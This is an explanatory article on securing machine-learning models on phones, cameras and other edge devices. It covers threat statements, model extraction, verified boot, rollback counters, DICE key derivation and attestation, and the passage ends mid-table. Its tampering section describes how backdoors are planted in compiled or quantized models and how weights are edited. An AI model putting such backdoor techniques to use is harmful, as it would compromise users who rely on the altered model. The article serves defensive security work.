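# Protecting Machine-Learning Models on Edge Devices: Hardware Trust, Software Packaging and the Gaps Between Them

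## What an edge model is and what surrounds it on the device

An edge device is a phone, camera, vehicle, drone, sensor or local computer that runs a machine-learning model itself instead of sending data to a data center. The model consists of an architecture, which fixes the order of the arithmetic, and a large set of learned numbers called weights. Together they determine what the model computes, and a company that deploys the model this way puts a copy of both on every device. Anyone who has both can run, copy or change the model.

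Edge devices vary enormously in memory. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists microcontroller boards (small, cheap, single-purpose computers) with between 340 KB and 1 MB of working memory, and a Samsung phone with 8 GB. Even the small boards can run useful models. *ExecuTorch* (Nachin, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's software for running models on devices, reports running a handwritten-digit recognizer on a Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a board with 520 KiB of memory. The model file took up 29 KiB, the program needed about 11 KiB of working memory, and recognizing each digit took 3.5 milliseconds.

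*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for running a model on an edge device instead of in a data center, which has far more computing power: real-time decisions, privacy, less network traffic and the ability to work offline. A drone avoiding a tree cannot wait for a distant server. Health workers in the Brazilian Amazon may have no connection, so the app in *Feasibility study of an AI-powered mobile app to support cutaneous leishmaniasis diagnosis* stores its model on the phone. A local model can also save money. Apple's developer talk *Integrate on-device AI models into your app using Core AI* (2026) points out that an app with a local model has no server to maintain and no bill that grows with use.

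### One photograph, from camera to answer

*A Real‐Time Mobile AI‐Assisted System for Skin Disease Prescreening* (Sutradhar, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes SkinLearn, an Android app that classifies a photo of skin as one of seven conditions without a network connection. The app is a useful example because it is ordinary. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses for AI on phones, divides such a system into four layers: input, model, runtime and hardware isolation.

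In the input layer, Android's camera library passes a frame to the app, and the app's own code shrinks it to 640 by 640 pixels and rescales the pixel values to the model's input range. The result is about 1.2 million numbers, one for each of three colors at each pixel. This step, called preprocessing, is ordinary app code outside the model, but someone who alters it can change the model's output without changing its weights.

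The model package is the set of files a device needs to run the model. Sutradhar and colleagues trained their model on a rented graphics processor and then converted it to a .tflite file, the format of Google's TensorFlow Lite. Google's successor to TensorFlow Lite, LiteRT, uses the same format. Apple's Core ML uses .mlmodel files, and ExecuTorch uses .pte files. InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026) reports that Apple announced a successor to Core ML in June 2026. The successor uses .aimodel files.

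These formats all record the operations, the weights and the shape of the input. The package adds whatever else the app needs to use the model, such as a list of labels or, for a language model, a tokenizer (the table that turns text into numbers). A .pte file, for instance, contains a list of instructions to carry out in order, followed by blocks of data. Some of these blocks may be parts of the model already compiled for a particular accelerator, a graphics or neural processor that does heavy arithmetic faster than the main processor. The developer can also move the weights into a separate .ptd file that several programs share.

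Most of a package is weights. The crop-leaf classifier in *A neural architecture search optimized lightweight attention ensemble model for nutrient deficiency* is a 28.9 MB .tflite file, and about 99% of it is data rather than a description of the model. In the standard Android example in Google's LiteRT documentation, the developer places the .tflite file in the app's assets folder. Anyone who unpacks the app can extract the file unless the developer adds some protection.

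The runtime is the software that executes the packaged model. It loads the file, reserves memory for inputs, outputs and intermediate results, and sends each operation to a processor that can perform it. If the accelerator does not support an operation, LiteRT runs it on another processor.

Many runtimes also rewrite the model on the device. In what Apple calls specialization, the phone compiles the model for its own chip and operating-system version, then saves the result for reuse. Compiling for Apple's neural processor can take over a minute, according to *Mobile AI is different* (2026), an engineer's account of building models for phones. The phone then holds the model in at least two forms, the file the publisher shipped and the compiled version, and while the app runs there are also weights in working memory. Huang and colleagues conclude that a defense has to cover all of these forms,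 so checking only the shipped file is not enough.

A small classifier can run without the accelerator, but much more slowly. On a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, Nachin and colleagues measured about 5 milliseconds per image for ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the main processor and 0.55 milliseconds on the neural processor. A vision transformer, which is a heavier model, took 65 and 3.8 milliseconds. A defense that forces the model off the accelerator loses this speed, which is a recurring problem in the design of protected inference.

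Finally, the model returns a confidence score for each condition, and SkinLearn draws the result over the picture. In one example it reports dermatofibroma, a benign growth, with 95% confidence. That score warrants some caution even when nobody is attacking the app. The model was right on 99.2% of images in its main dataset, but the same design, retrained on a second, much smaller dataset, was right on 71.4%.

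An app built this way does not use the fourth layer, hardware isolation. Everything from the camera frame to the label passes through the ordinary operating system, meaning Android and its apps.

### Who supplies each layer

At least five kinds of party can have a hand in that one answer.

| Part of the system | In the skin app | Usual supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and access to it | Phone camera, Android camera library | Device maker and operating-system vendor |
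| Preprocessing and display | Resizing the photo, drawing the label | App developer |
| Model package | Trained weights in a .tflite file | Model owner, often with the app developer doing the packing |
| Runtime | TensorFlow Lite | Operating-system vendor or a software project such as ExecuTorch |
| Accelerator and its compiler | Graphics or neural processor, if used | Chip maker |
| Isolated hardware | Not used | Chip maker, with the device maker deciding how to set it up |

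Sometimes one company or team fills several of these roles. In SkinLearn, the app developers trained the model themselves. Apple designs the chip, the phone, the operating system and several of the models. On Android, more companies are usually involved. LiteRT supports neural processors from Samsung, Google, MediaTek and Qualcomm, and Google's announcement of the current version, *LiteRT* (Wang, Parikh and colleagues, 2026), mentions hundreds of chip variants with such processors. An app developer who wants to reach most phones therefore ships one model to many different chips and cannot choose their security features.

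In another arrangement, the operating system supplies the model and apps call it. Android offers Google's Gemini Nano to apps through a system component named AICore. Apple's own models work similarly. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, traced the process on a Mac and found that an app sends its request to a system service, which opens a session with a separate process that runs the model. The operating-system vendor, rather than the app developer, is then responsible for protecting the model file. The vendor also controls much of the surrounding software.

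### What runs on devices in late 2026

Classifiers like SkinLearn are the older, smaller kind of edge model. Phones now also run language models, which are so large that only phones with enough memory get them.

Over 140 million devices had Gemini Nano in April, according to Google (2026). *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) explains that the next generation, Gemini Nano 4, builds on the openly released Gemma 4. Gemma 4 comes in two sizes for phones. The Decoder reports that the smaller is about 1.3 GB, for phones with 6 GB of memory, and the larger is about 2.5 GB, for phones with at least 8 GB. Both sizes are for quantized models, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save space. Newer hardware also matters. By the end of August, Google listed only seven phones for Gemini Nano 4, according to *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (Keverenge,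 2026).

Apple describes two on-device language models, one with 3 billion weights and one with 20 billion. The larger does not fit in a phone's working memory, so it stays in flash storage and the device loads only some of its weights for each request, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time. TechSpot's *iOS 27's most advanced on-device AI needs 12GB of RAM* (2026) reports that it still needs a device with 12 GB of memory. In Simon's measurements on a Mac, the larger model's main file was 4.95 GB, or about two bits per weight. The model and its accompanying safety models used 2.0 GiB of memory shortly after a long request, while a conventional open model of the same class used about 15 GiB.

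App developers have less memory to work with than these figures suggest. *Mobile AI is different* estimates that an app on a phone with 8 GB of memory can use about 2 GB before the system is likely to shut it down. It also notes that Google's Pixel 11 Pro has less memory than the Pixel 10 Pro because memory is so expensive. Any protection that keeps an extra copy of the weights has to fit in the same limited memory.

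Download size is a further constraint. In Apple's talk, the example app uses a small language model and a 623 MB model that cuts objects out of photos, which together add over 1 GB to the download. The presenter moves them out of the app so that only users who want the feature download them. The models then arrive separately from the app, so something has to verify that the right files arrived.

### What the owner gives up by leaving the cloud

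With a cloud model, the phone sends a photo and receives an answer, while the weights stay on machines the model owner runs or rents. On an edge device, the owner loses control of four things.

A model on an edge device is most obviously exposed in storage, where the person with the phone can copy the model's files and keep the copy after deleting the app. It is also exposed in memory, where whoever controls the operating system can look at the weights while the runtime is using them. The chip itself is exposed too, because the holder of a camera or a drone can open the case and spend weeks measuring the chip's power use or disturbing its voltage, whereas a data center keeps strangers away from its processors.

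The fourth is the number of queries. A cloud service can count requests, slow them down, or close an account that sends a suspicious number, though this does not stop every attempt to imitate a model from its answers. On an offline device, the model owner cannot see the queries. At the speed Nachin and colleagues measured for ResNet-50, one phone could in principle classify more than 150 million images in a day, though heat would slow it down.

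### Hashes, signatures, encryption and isolation

Most of the defenses against all this rest on a few basic ideas.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a fixed-length number, called a hash, that serves as the file's fingerprint. In the widely used SHA-256, the hash is 256 bits long. Changing one weight in a model changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. A device that has the correct hash can therefore detect a changed file, but it still has to get that hash from somewhere.

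A digital signature deals with that. The publisher computes the signature from the file's hash and a private key that only the publisher has, and the device checks it with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly this file. The signature doesn't hide the file's contents or guarantee that the model is good. Oesch and colleagues point out that an officially released model can still contain a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off.

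Encryption at rest scrambles the model file in storage, so a thief who copies the flash chip gets nothing usable without the key. But the device has to decrypt the weights to run the model, because ordinary arithmetic does not work on encrypted data, and the decrypted weights are readable in memory. Protecting a model in use means preventing anyone else from accessing that memory during the computation. Some chips help by encrypting data as it leaves the processor for external memory and decrypting it when it returns.

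A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a region of a processor whose code and data the ordinary operating system cannot read or change. Arm's TrustZone is a common example. An attacker who takes over Android completely should still be unable to read model weights inside the TEE, if the hardware and the code inside the TEE are sound. However, Oesch and colleagues note that TEEs on edge devices usually have little memory, and many microcontrollers have no TEE at all, according to Huckelberry and colleagues.

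These ideas lead to two kinds of protection, hardware trust and software packaging. Chip and device makers build hardware trust, which includes checked start-up, device keys and isolated execution. Software publishers handle packaging, which includes signing, encrypting and updating the model's files. They divide the work this way largely because a chip has to serve any app and a publisher has to support chips it did not choose.

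## Deciding what to protect and from whom

Whether a product needs hardware trust, careful packaging or both depends on who might attack it and what they want. Engineers settle this in a threat statement, a short document that names the things worth protecting, the likely attackers and what each can do. Oesch and colleagues suggest building it around three questions: what an attacker can get from a single device, what that makes possible against other devices, and how the defenders will notice a change they didn't approve and recover from it.

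### Four kinds of attacker

Oesch and colleagues sort attackers by the access they have. An attacker with input and query access can only control what the device's camera or microphone picks up and watch how the device responds. An attacker with software control runs an app, a driver or the whole operating system, but stays outside the TEE. An attacker who has captured the device can read its storage, try its debugging connections, measure its power use and attempt limited fault injection (disturbing the chip so that it makes mistakes). An attacker with laboratory access can also open the chip's casing and probe its circuits.

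This order is only rough. Some fault attacks start from software, and a person who holds a phone does not automatically control its TEE. Oesch and colleagues treat the theft of a publisher's signing keys and attacks on the supply chain separately from their main scenario. They assume that the company releasing the model is honest and still controls its release process.

Attackers with software control can have different levels of access, so a threat statement has to be more specific than "malware". Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, distinguished several such attackers when studying the models that Apple builds into its operating systems. An ordinary app can load models through Apple's public interface but cannot change system files. An intruder with root access, meaning full administrative rights, can read every model on the device but cannot rewrite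 the built-in ones. Rewriting those requires a jailbroken device, where someone has also defeated the start-up checks.

A threat statement also helps a company decide which problems to set aside. Agyemang and colleagues found that one of Apple's hand-gesture models crashes the app that loads it. Apple reproduced the crash but declined the report, and the researchers agreed with its reasoning that someone who loads the model crashes only their own app.

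### Five goals that do not imply one another

Oesch and colleagues list five things a defender may want:

- confidentiality, which means keeping the weights and the keys secret
- integrity, which means that nobody can make unapproved changes to the model, its settings or the updates it receives
- correct execution at every step between the input and the answer
- robustness to adversarial inputs (inputs altered to make the model give a wrong answer), along with protection of the training data
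- the ability to contain a break-in and recover across the whole fleet, meaning all the devices that run the product

A device can achieve any one of these and still lack another. Keeping a model's weights confidential does not stop it from misreading an altered image, which is a failure of robustness. Training the model to cope with altered images improves robustness but does not protect integrity, because someone could still replace the model's file.

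Apple's built-in models are an example of integrity without confidentiality. They sit on a system volume that Apple signs and the device checks at startup, so an intruder on a normal device cannot alter them. Yet Agyemang and colleagues could read learned weights in 368 of the 1,137 model files and folders they collected, most of which came from Apple's public software images.

Correct execution does not guarantee confidentiality either. In Slalom, an example given by Oesch and colleagues, a TEE checks an untrusted accelerator's arithmetic. The TEE can catch a wrong result, but the accelerator still has access to the weights. Recovery has a similar limit, because a company can cut a stolen camera off from future updates and keys but cannot retrieve weights that somebody has already copied.

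Research on these goals is uneven. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defenses. About a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defense papers dealt with model theft. Roughly a third of the attack papers covered adversarial inputs, but none of the defense papers did. The search included only work on models that run on devices, so it missed the large general literature on adversarial inputs. Still, a company that picks a defense from this field will probably get one that keeps weights secret, whether or not theft is its main worry.

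### The owner's model and the user's data

"Protecting on-device AI" can mean keeping a company's model from the person who owns the phone, or keeping that person's photos, messages and passwords from other software on the phone. The list of five goals mentions the model and its training data but not the user's own data, so a threat statement needs a separate line for user data.

*TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a way to run language models inside Arm's TrustZone to protect a company's model from the phone's user. A user who jailbreaks their phone could leak a model that cost millions of dollars to develop.

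*KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2025) analyzed 490,119 Android apps to see how many use trusted hardware to protect their users' data. Since 2011, apps have been able to keep cryptographic keys in this hardware, where a malicious app cannot extract them even if it takes over the main operating system. Of the apps whose developers say they process sensitive user data, 56.3% did not use the hardware. Only about 5% of apps that collect such data used its strongest form, a security chip separate from the main processor.

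The same hardware can serve both aims. *FlexServe* (2026), another design for running language models on phones, is motivated by the weakness of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Android's Linux kernel has about 40 million lines of code and 9,756 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. An attacker who takes over the kernel while a language model is running can steal the company's weights and the user's chat history or screen contents. Running the model in memory the kernel cannot read makes both the weights and the user's data safer.

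However, the attackers are different. A phone's owner helps protect their own photos from malware by installing updates and usually keeping the phone close by. But that same owner may be the one attacking the company's model, and can refuse updates and spend months with the phone on a workbench. A TEE that resists software attacks but not physical measurement may therefore be good enough for the photos but not for the model. Keeping the model secret also doesn't guarantee that the photos stay private, because an app can keep its weights in a TEE and still upload every picture it takes.

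### Extracting a model with software

Extraction means recovering a model's weights or architecture from the device, and it often requires no special hardware. In static extraction, the attacker downloads an app, unpacks it and looks for files with names, formats and sizes typical of models, without having to run the app. Encrypting the model file stops this, at least if the key is not in the same package.

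Dynamic extraction gets around the encryption. The attacker runs the app on their own phone and copies the weights from memory once the app has decrypted them. Neither method involves a victim's device.

In *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) imagine an attacker, Alice, trying to steal the model from a health app that diagnoses conditions such as skin cancer, and a defender, Bob, trying to stop her. Alice unpacks the app, but Bob has encrypted the model. She tries to read it from memory, but Bob runs it in a TEE. She then studies the data that moves in and out of the TEE, and Bob scrambles the patterns. Finally, she trains an imitation on the model's answers, and Bob makes some of those answers misleading.

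Bob's early defenses are still worth having because each one slows Alice down. A program can unpack thousands of apps automatically, but to read models from memory, Alice usually has to get each app to run its model first, sometimes after registering an account. Nayan and colleagues conclude that ordinary encryption is very effective against large-scale theft, even though it does not stop a determined person with one target.

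#### How many models are unprotected

The best-known measurement of model protection in apps is now several years old. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, searched them for models, and counted a model as protected only if its file looked encrypted. Nayan and colleagues later ran the same search tool on a larger collection of apps. The newest count, by Agyemang and colleagues, covers Apple's own models.

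| Study | Sample | Share readable without decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 Android apps, of which 1,468 contained models | 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 to 2023, containing 16,500 models | 48.8% of models, or 33.8% after removing duplicates |
| Agyemang and colleagues | 1,137 model files and folders from Apple's system software | 368 (32%) |

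These percentages do not form a trend, because each study counted something different. Sun and colleagues' 41% is a share of apps. They also give a share of models, 77%, but their counts (4,254 of 6,522) work out to 65%. Protection also varied by store. Only 26% of the Google Play apps with models protected them, compared with 66% in the largest Chinese store, where many apps used face-recognition models bought from specialist companies.

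The Apple figure needs the most care. The researchers found no encryption they could recognize in any of the files, so the figure does not mean that the other 68% were encrypted. Many of the rest used compressed or unusual formats that the scan could not confirm as plain numbers. The figure may also be too high, because 43 of the 281 blocks of weights they counted passed only a weak test. The count by Nayan and colleagues is a better guide to apps by outside developers, but it stops in 2023, before small language models became common on phones.

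Many developers leave their models unprotected. When Sun and colleagues contacted 12 large companies whose models had leaked, five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and two said they had no practical way to protect them. Nayan and colleagues report that the available tools often work with only one vendor's products or one software framework. Academic defenses concentrated on TensorFlow, for example, but only about 7% of the models in the Nayan team's collection were purely TensorFlow.

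#### How well encryption holds up in memory

Evidence on dynamic extraction is thinner and looks contradictory at first. Sun and colleagues tried 82 apps with encrypted models, got the model to run in 29, and recovered models from 18 of those (62%, though their paper prints 66%). Developers often buy the same model from one supplier, so those 18 successes affected 347 apps. In most cases they describe in detail, the app released the memory without erasing the decrypted weights. They recovered models even from a loan app that had encrypted each model individually and then encrypted the bundle.

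Nayan and colleagues picked 10 encrypted models at random and recovered none of them completely, mostly because of obstacles other than encryption. Some apps resisted the researchers' tools or never ran the model, and others required a local phone number or bank account, which would not stop an attacker living in the right country. The result shows that the method is laborious, but provides little evidence about how safe a decrypted model is in memory.

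Someone who steals a complete copy of a model may not be able to use it immediately, because the file may not show what the inputs should look like or what each output means. Sun and colleagues nevertheless judged that more than 81% of the apps in their study contained models that someone could use directly. A tool called DeMistify avoids the problem by reusing the app's own code along with the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that it got models working for outsiders in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83%. For a developer who wants to stop others from using a model, rather than from reading it, that figure matters more than the memory experiments.

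### Tampering with a model

An attacker can steal a model using only their own phone, but to tamper with one, they usually have to change the copy that another person relies on. Researchers have shown several ways to do this, each requiring different access.

*DeepPayload* (2021) describes an attack that adds a branch to a finished, compiled model. The attacker takes the file apart into its graph of operations, adds a detector for a chosen trigger and a few operators that change the answer when the detector fires, then puts the file back together. The attacker does not need the training data or have to retrain the original model. In tests on five models, with real-world samples from 30 users, the trigger worked 93.5% of the time. The branch added less than 2 milliseconds to each run and lowered accuracy by no more than 1.4%, so a user would be unlikely to notice. Tsiatsikas and colleagues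 report that the attack succeeded on 54 of 116 Android apps. To use it against someone, an attacker must replace the model in a copy of the app, get that person to install the copy, and later put the trigger in front of the camera.

*Hiding a backdoor until quantization.* Quantizing a model rounds its weights to a small set of values. If those values are whole numbers, nearly identical weights of 2.49 and 2.51 become 2 and 3. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that combines many such small errors. The full-precision model behaves normally, and the backdoor becomes active only when the developer converts the weights to 8-bit numbers. The attacker never touches the phone but must prepare the model before conversion, for instance by publishing a pretrained model that a developer adopts. The developer may then unknowingly sign and ship the backdoored file. Testing the full-precision version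 will not reveal the backdoor, so the developer also needs to test the converted file.

Mobile formats are meant for running a model, not for editing its weights, but Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON, an attack that rebuilds the model in an editable form and calculates new weights without any training. It can plant a backdoor while leaving the answers to ordinary inputs intact. The attacker needs write access to the model file and has to find the few weights that matter among what may be millions.

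In a very small model, it is easy to find the weights that matter. Agyemang and colleagues worked on a virtual iPhone and edited an Apple model that helps decide how to present suggestions. Its weight file is 208 bytes long. Changing four weights, or 16 bytes, reversed the model's answer on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. They found nothing that checked the weights after start-up. But the edit required a jailbroken device, and restarting the device restored the original behavior. They also did not observe the phone acting on a changed answer. They did not report this to Apple because an attacker would already need extensive control of the device.

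*Changing the preprocessing.* The attacker can leave the model alone and change the app code that prepares its input, for example by rotating the picture or altering its colors. This requires no knowledge of the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a study in which it worked on about 82% of 320 apps built with Google's ML Kit, a library of ready-made machine-learning features. The attacker again has to alter the app and get someone to install it. The model's hash and signature remain valid, so checking the model file cannot catch the attack. Of the five goals, the attack defeats correct execution but leaves model integrity intact.

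#### How realistic the attacks are

Huang and colleagues doubt that many of these attacks would work outside the laboratory. They point out that an attacker who has the model on their own phone does not control anyone else's phone. The user normally takes the photo and chooses which apps to install, so an attacker who wants to alter the input or distribute a modified app has to interfere with one of those choices and may get caught. Backdoors are hard to add to a read-only model without visible changes, and important weights are hard to locate. They add that unusual formats and home-made encryption can slow down an attacker trying to steal the model.

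This is a good reason to read the success rates with caution. The 93.5% for DeepPayload applies only once the altered model is running and the trigger is in view, and does not measure how often an attacker could get that far.

The argument is less reassuring for other edge devices. A doorbell camera's input comes mostly from strangers, so an attacker can show it a trigger by walking up to it. A drone or a roadside sensor may spend hours unattended, and somebody could take it, alter it and put it back. The argument also does little to rule out the quantization attack, in which the developer distributes the model. Threat statements are needed largely because the realistic assumptions depend on the product.

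### Writing a claim that someone can test

"The camera protects its model" is not a claim anyone can test. Oesch and colleagues say a meaningful claim should state the attacker's budget:

- how many queries the attacker can make
- how many side-channel traces they can collect (a trace is a recording of, say, the chip's power use during one run)
- how much time they have
- what equipment they have
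- how many devices they have captured

The budget should roughly reflect what the attacker stands to gain. Sun and colleagues estimated that copying a commercial face-recognition model could save a competitor about $772,000 in development costs, nearly all of it a year's salary for five engineers. A license to use one supplier's models offline cost between $50,000 and $200,000 a year. These figures are old, but they suggest that an afternoon's test with a laptop would prove little about how well a valuable model is protected.

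For example, a home security camera that runs a model on the device to recognize people and parcels needs at least two claims, because the maker wants to protect the model from buyers and the household wants to protect its video from malware. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | The maker's model, against a buyer | The household's video, against malware |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Nobody recovers the weights or the key that decrypts them | Nobody obtains images from the camera |
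| Attacker | Device capture | Software control, with root access but no control over start-up |
| Queries | 24 million | No limit |
| Traces | 1 million | None |
| Time | 28 days | 28 days |
| Equipment | $10,000 of measuring equipment, without opening the chip | A laptop and a network connection |
| Devices captured | Three | None |
| The claim fails if | The tester recovers the weights of any layer, or a working key | The tester obtains a single image |
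| Outside the claim | Laboratory access, and imitating the model from its answers | Physical access, and the maker's online service |

The entries have to be consistent with each other. A camera that processes 10 images a second will answer about 24 million queries in 28 days, so a limit of 1 million queries would make no sense, because a buyer could pass it in 28 hours. The number of devices matters because an attacker with three cameras can break one while learning how it works and still have two left. The testers should also know how the defense works and adapt their attacks to it, since Oesch and colleagues warn that showing that a naive attack fails is not enough.

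Filling in the second column exposes a problem with the design. In an ordinary camera, each image passes through the main operating system on its way to the model. Malware with root access can copy the image there, so the claim is false however well a TEE protects the model. To make it true, the maker would have to connect the image sensor directly to the isolated environment and encrypt the video before it leaves that environment. Otherwise, the maker should make a weaker claim.

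The exclusions deserve as much attention as the budget. In 2021, attackers got into the systems of Verkada, whose security cameras ran AI on the device. According to Oesch and colleagues, the company had neglected basic measures such as strong, unique passwords, and the attackers gained access to 150,000 live customer cameras. A camera could pass both tests in the table and still be exposed this way, so the maker needs a third claim for its online service.

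## Setting up trust in the device: keys, verified boot and attestation

Both claims for the security camera rely on hardware. The household's claim holds only if malware cannot control how the camera starts up, and the maker's claim holds only if the camera can keep a decryption key where a buyer cannot read it. Software alone cannot ensure either condition, because an attacker who can replace the program that checks a file can also remove the check. Hardware makers therefore start from a few components that nobody can replace after manufacture, and build every later check on them.

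### The root of trust

A root of trust is a component that the device's other security checks assume is correct. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for components that somebody has to vouch for because the device produces no evidence about them.

Trusted Firmware-A's *Trusted Board Boot*, which documents reference start-up software for Arm processors, describes a root of trust with two parts. One is the first piece of start-up code, stored in read-only memory (ROM). The other is the public key of the company that signs the device's software, or a hash of that key. Many chips store the key or hash in one-time-programmable memory, such as fuses that the maker can burn but not restore. An attacker gains nothing by reading a public key, so the hardware only has to prevent changes to it.

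A device also needs its own secret for encrypting files and signing reports. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a security subsystem that contains a random key unique to each device. The encryption hardware can use this key but never passes it to any software, including the subsystem's own operating system. Someone who takes over that software could use the device to decrypt data, but could not copy the key to a faster computer.

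Device makers can keep a secret in several places. The cheapest is a file that only the operating system can read, but an attacker with root access can copy it. A TEE keeps the secret from the operating system, but it usually runs on the same processor as the attacker's software. A secure element is a separate chip with its own processor and storage, and good ones also resist power measurement, voltage changes and attempts to open the casing. A trusted platform module (TPM), common in PCs, stores keys and measurements, which are hashes of the code the device has loaded. However, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, another component has to take the measurements and supply them to the TPM, so the TPM's records are only as reliable as that component.

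Apple combines these approaches. The Secure Enclave is on the main chip but has its own processor. On devices released since fall 2020, it works with a separate storage chip that counts wrong passcodes and erases the data needed for decryption after too many. Chips like this are too small to run a model, so they can protect the key that decrypts a model's weights but not the decrypted weights.

### Verified boot, stage by stage

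In verified boot, each program checks the next one before running it. The steps below show one possible sequence on an Android device with an Arm processor. The first three follow Trusted Firmware-A, and the last two follow the Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0*.

1. The ROM code loads a certificate for the second-stage loader. It checks the signature, then hashes the public key in the certificate and compares the result with the hash stored in the chip.
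2. The ROM code hashes the loader itself and compares that with the hash in the certificate. If they match, it runs the loader.
3. The loader checks the low-level firmware, the TEE's operating system and the bootloader for Android, using further certificates that lead back to the same key.
4. The bootloader checks the signature on vbmeta, a small block of data containing hashes for the rest of the system. It then hashes the partition that holds the kernel and compares the result.
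5. The kernel checks the system partition, which is too large to hash at every start, one block at a time as it reads it.

The last step uses a hash tree. The maker hashes every block of the partition, then hashes groups of those hashes, and continues until one hash remains. This final hash is stored in the signed vbmeta data, and changing any block would change it. To check a block, the kernel needs only that block and the few hashes that connect it to the top of the tree.

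The companies involved do not have to share a signing key. Trusted Firmware-A also supports designs in which the companies responsible for the TEE and the ordinary operating system each have their own root key. Android's vbmeta can delegate responsibility for a partition to another company by including that company's public key.

Verified boot covers only certain partitions, so a model's protection depends on where it is stored. A model that ships as part of the system partition gets the same protection as the rest of the system, much like Apple's built-in models. A model that an app downloads later is stored with the user's data, which verified boot does not check, so the app has to check the file itself. Verified boot also does not protect against flaws in approved software, so an attacker can still break into a correctly signed kernel while it is running.

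Many Android phones let their owners turn off verified boot enforcement by unlocking the bootloader. The phone must ask for physical confirmation, erase all user data and show a warning for at least 10 seconds at each start. Erasing the data protects the owner from a thief, but it does little to protect a company's model, because the owner can unlock the phone, reinstall the app and look for the weights with full administrative rights.

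### Rollback counters

A signature remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the software it covers. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes an attack in which an intruder takes over a running phone, installs an older release with a known flaw and restarts the phone. The old release passes every signature check, and the intruder uses its flaw to gain permanent control of the phone.

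Rollback protection adds a number to each signed release, and the maker raises this number after fixing a security flaw. The device stores the highest number it has accepted and refuses any release with a lower one. Many phones keep two copies of the system so they can return to the old one if an update fails. When such a phone updates from release 42 to release 43, it raises its stored number to 43 only after release 43 has started successfully. From then on, it refuses to start release 42.

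The counter must stay reliable even if an attacker controls Android, so the bootloader keeps it in tamper-evident storage and can detect changes made from inside Android. Copperhead's *verified boot* says the Pixel 2 keeps the counter in a replay-protected section of storage. XDA Developers' *Android Oreo’s rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie* reports that rollback protection became mandatory for phones launching with Android 9.

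A maker may not use this mechanism well. In Android's build system, a release's number is 0 unless the maker sets it. If the maker leaves every release at 0, the phone will accept all of them, including those with known flaws.

### A storage key for one device in one state

A device can also make its encryption keys depend on the software it booted. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* describes in detail how to do this. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) is an industry specification that needs little more than ROM code and a secret stored in fuses, so it suits small chips without a TPM.

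At start-up, the ROM code reads the device secret, which is at least 256 bits long, and measures the program it is about to run. It feeds both into a key derivation function (KDF), which turns one secret into others without revealing the original. Leaving out some labels and lengths, the two main results are:

```
attestation secret = KDF(device secret, hash(code, configuration, authority, mode, hidden))
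storage secret     = KDF(device secret, hash(authority, mode, hidden))
```

"Authority" represents the signing keys that verified boot accepts. "Mode" records whether the device started normally, for debugging, for recovery or without being set up. "Hidden" is an optional value that does not appear in any certificate, such as a number that the maker changes when the device gets a new owner.

The ROM code then locks the device secret so that later software cannot read it, and passes on only the results. Each program can repeat the calculation for the next one, using its own secrets in place of the device secret, and must then destroy or lock those secrets. An app that runs late in the sequence therefore cannot work out the bootloader's keys.

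| What changes | Attestation secret | Storage secret |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same | Same |
| The maker installs a signed update | Different | Same |
| The device starts in debug mode | Different | Different |
| The device accepts a different signing authority | Different | Different |
| Someone moves the storage to another device | Different | Different |

The storage secret deliberately does not depend on the code, because otherwise every update would lock the device out of its own files. But this means that any program signed by the same authority can obtain the same secret, including an old release with a known flaw. That is why Google says sealing, its term for this kind of encryption, works well only alongside verified boot. A rollback counter closes the remaining gap by preventing the old release from starting.

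Apple ties some of its keys more closely to the software by deriving them from the device's unique key and a hash of the Secure Enclave's operating system. Apple's *Protecting user data in the face of attack* explains that this is meant to make the keys unavailable if someone changes the system version or security settings without the user's authorization.

The camera's maker could use the storage secret to encrypt the model's decryption key. A thief who copied the camera's flash memory into a second camera could not then decrypt the model, even if both cameras ran identical software.

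### Reporting the device's state to a server

The checks described so far all happen inside the device, so a remote server cannot see their results. Attestation gives the server a signed report. Birkholz and colleagues describe the general scheme in RFC 9334, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

The device is the attester, and its report is the evidence. A verifier examines the evidence, and a relying party uses the verifier's conclusion to decide what to allow. The verifier also needs information from manufacturers. The chip maker typically supplies an endorsement, such as a certificate for the device's public key, and the software maker supplies reference values, which are the measurements of approved releases.

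Suppose the camera asks its maker's server for the key to a new model. The server is the relying party, and the maker runs the verifier as a separate service.

1. The server asks the verifier for a nonce, an unpredictable number for use only once, and passes it to the camera.
2. An isolated part of the camera combines the nonce with the measurements from start-up and signs them with the camera's attestation key.
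3. The server forwards this report to the verifier. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce, the time since it issued the nonce and the measurements.
4. The verifier returns its result, and the server decides whether to release the key.

The table shows three reports the server might receive after sending the nonce 58213. The details are made up, and a real nonce would be much longer.

| | Valid report | Replayed report | Report from an outdated camera |
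|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid | Valid | Valid |
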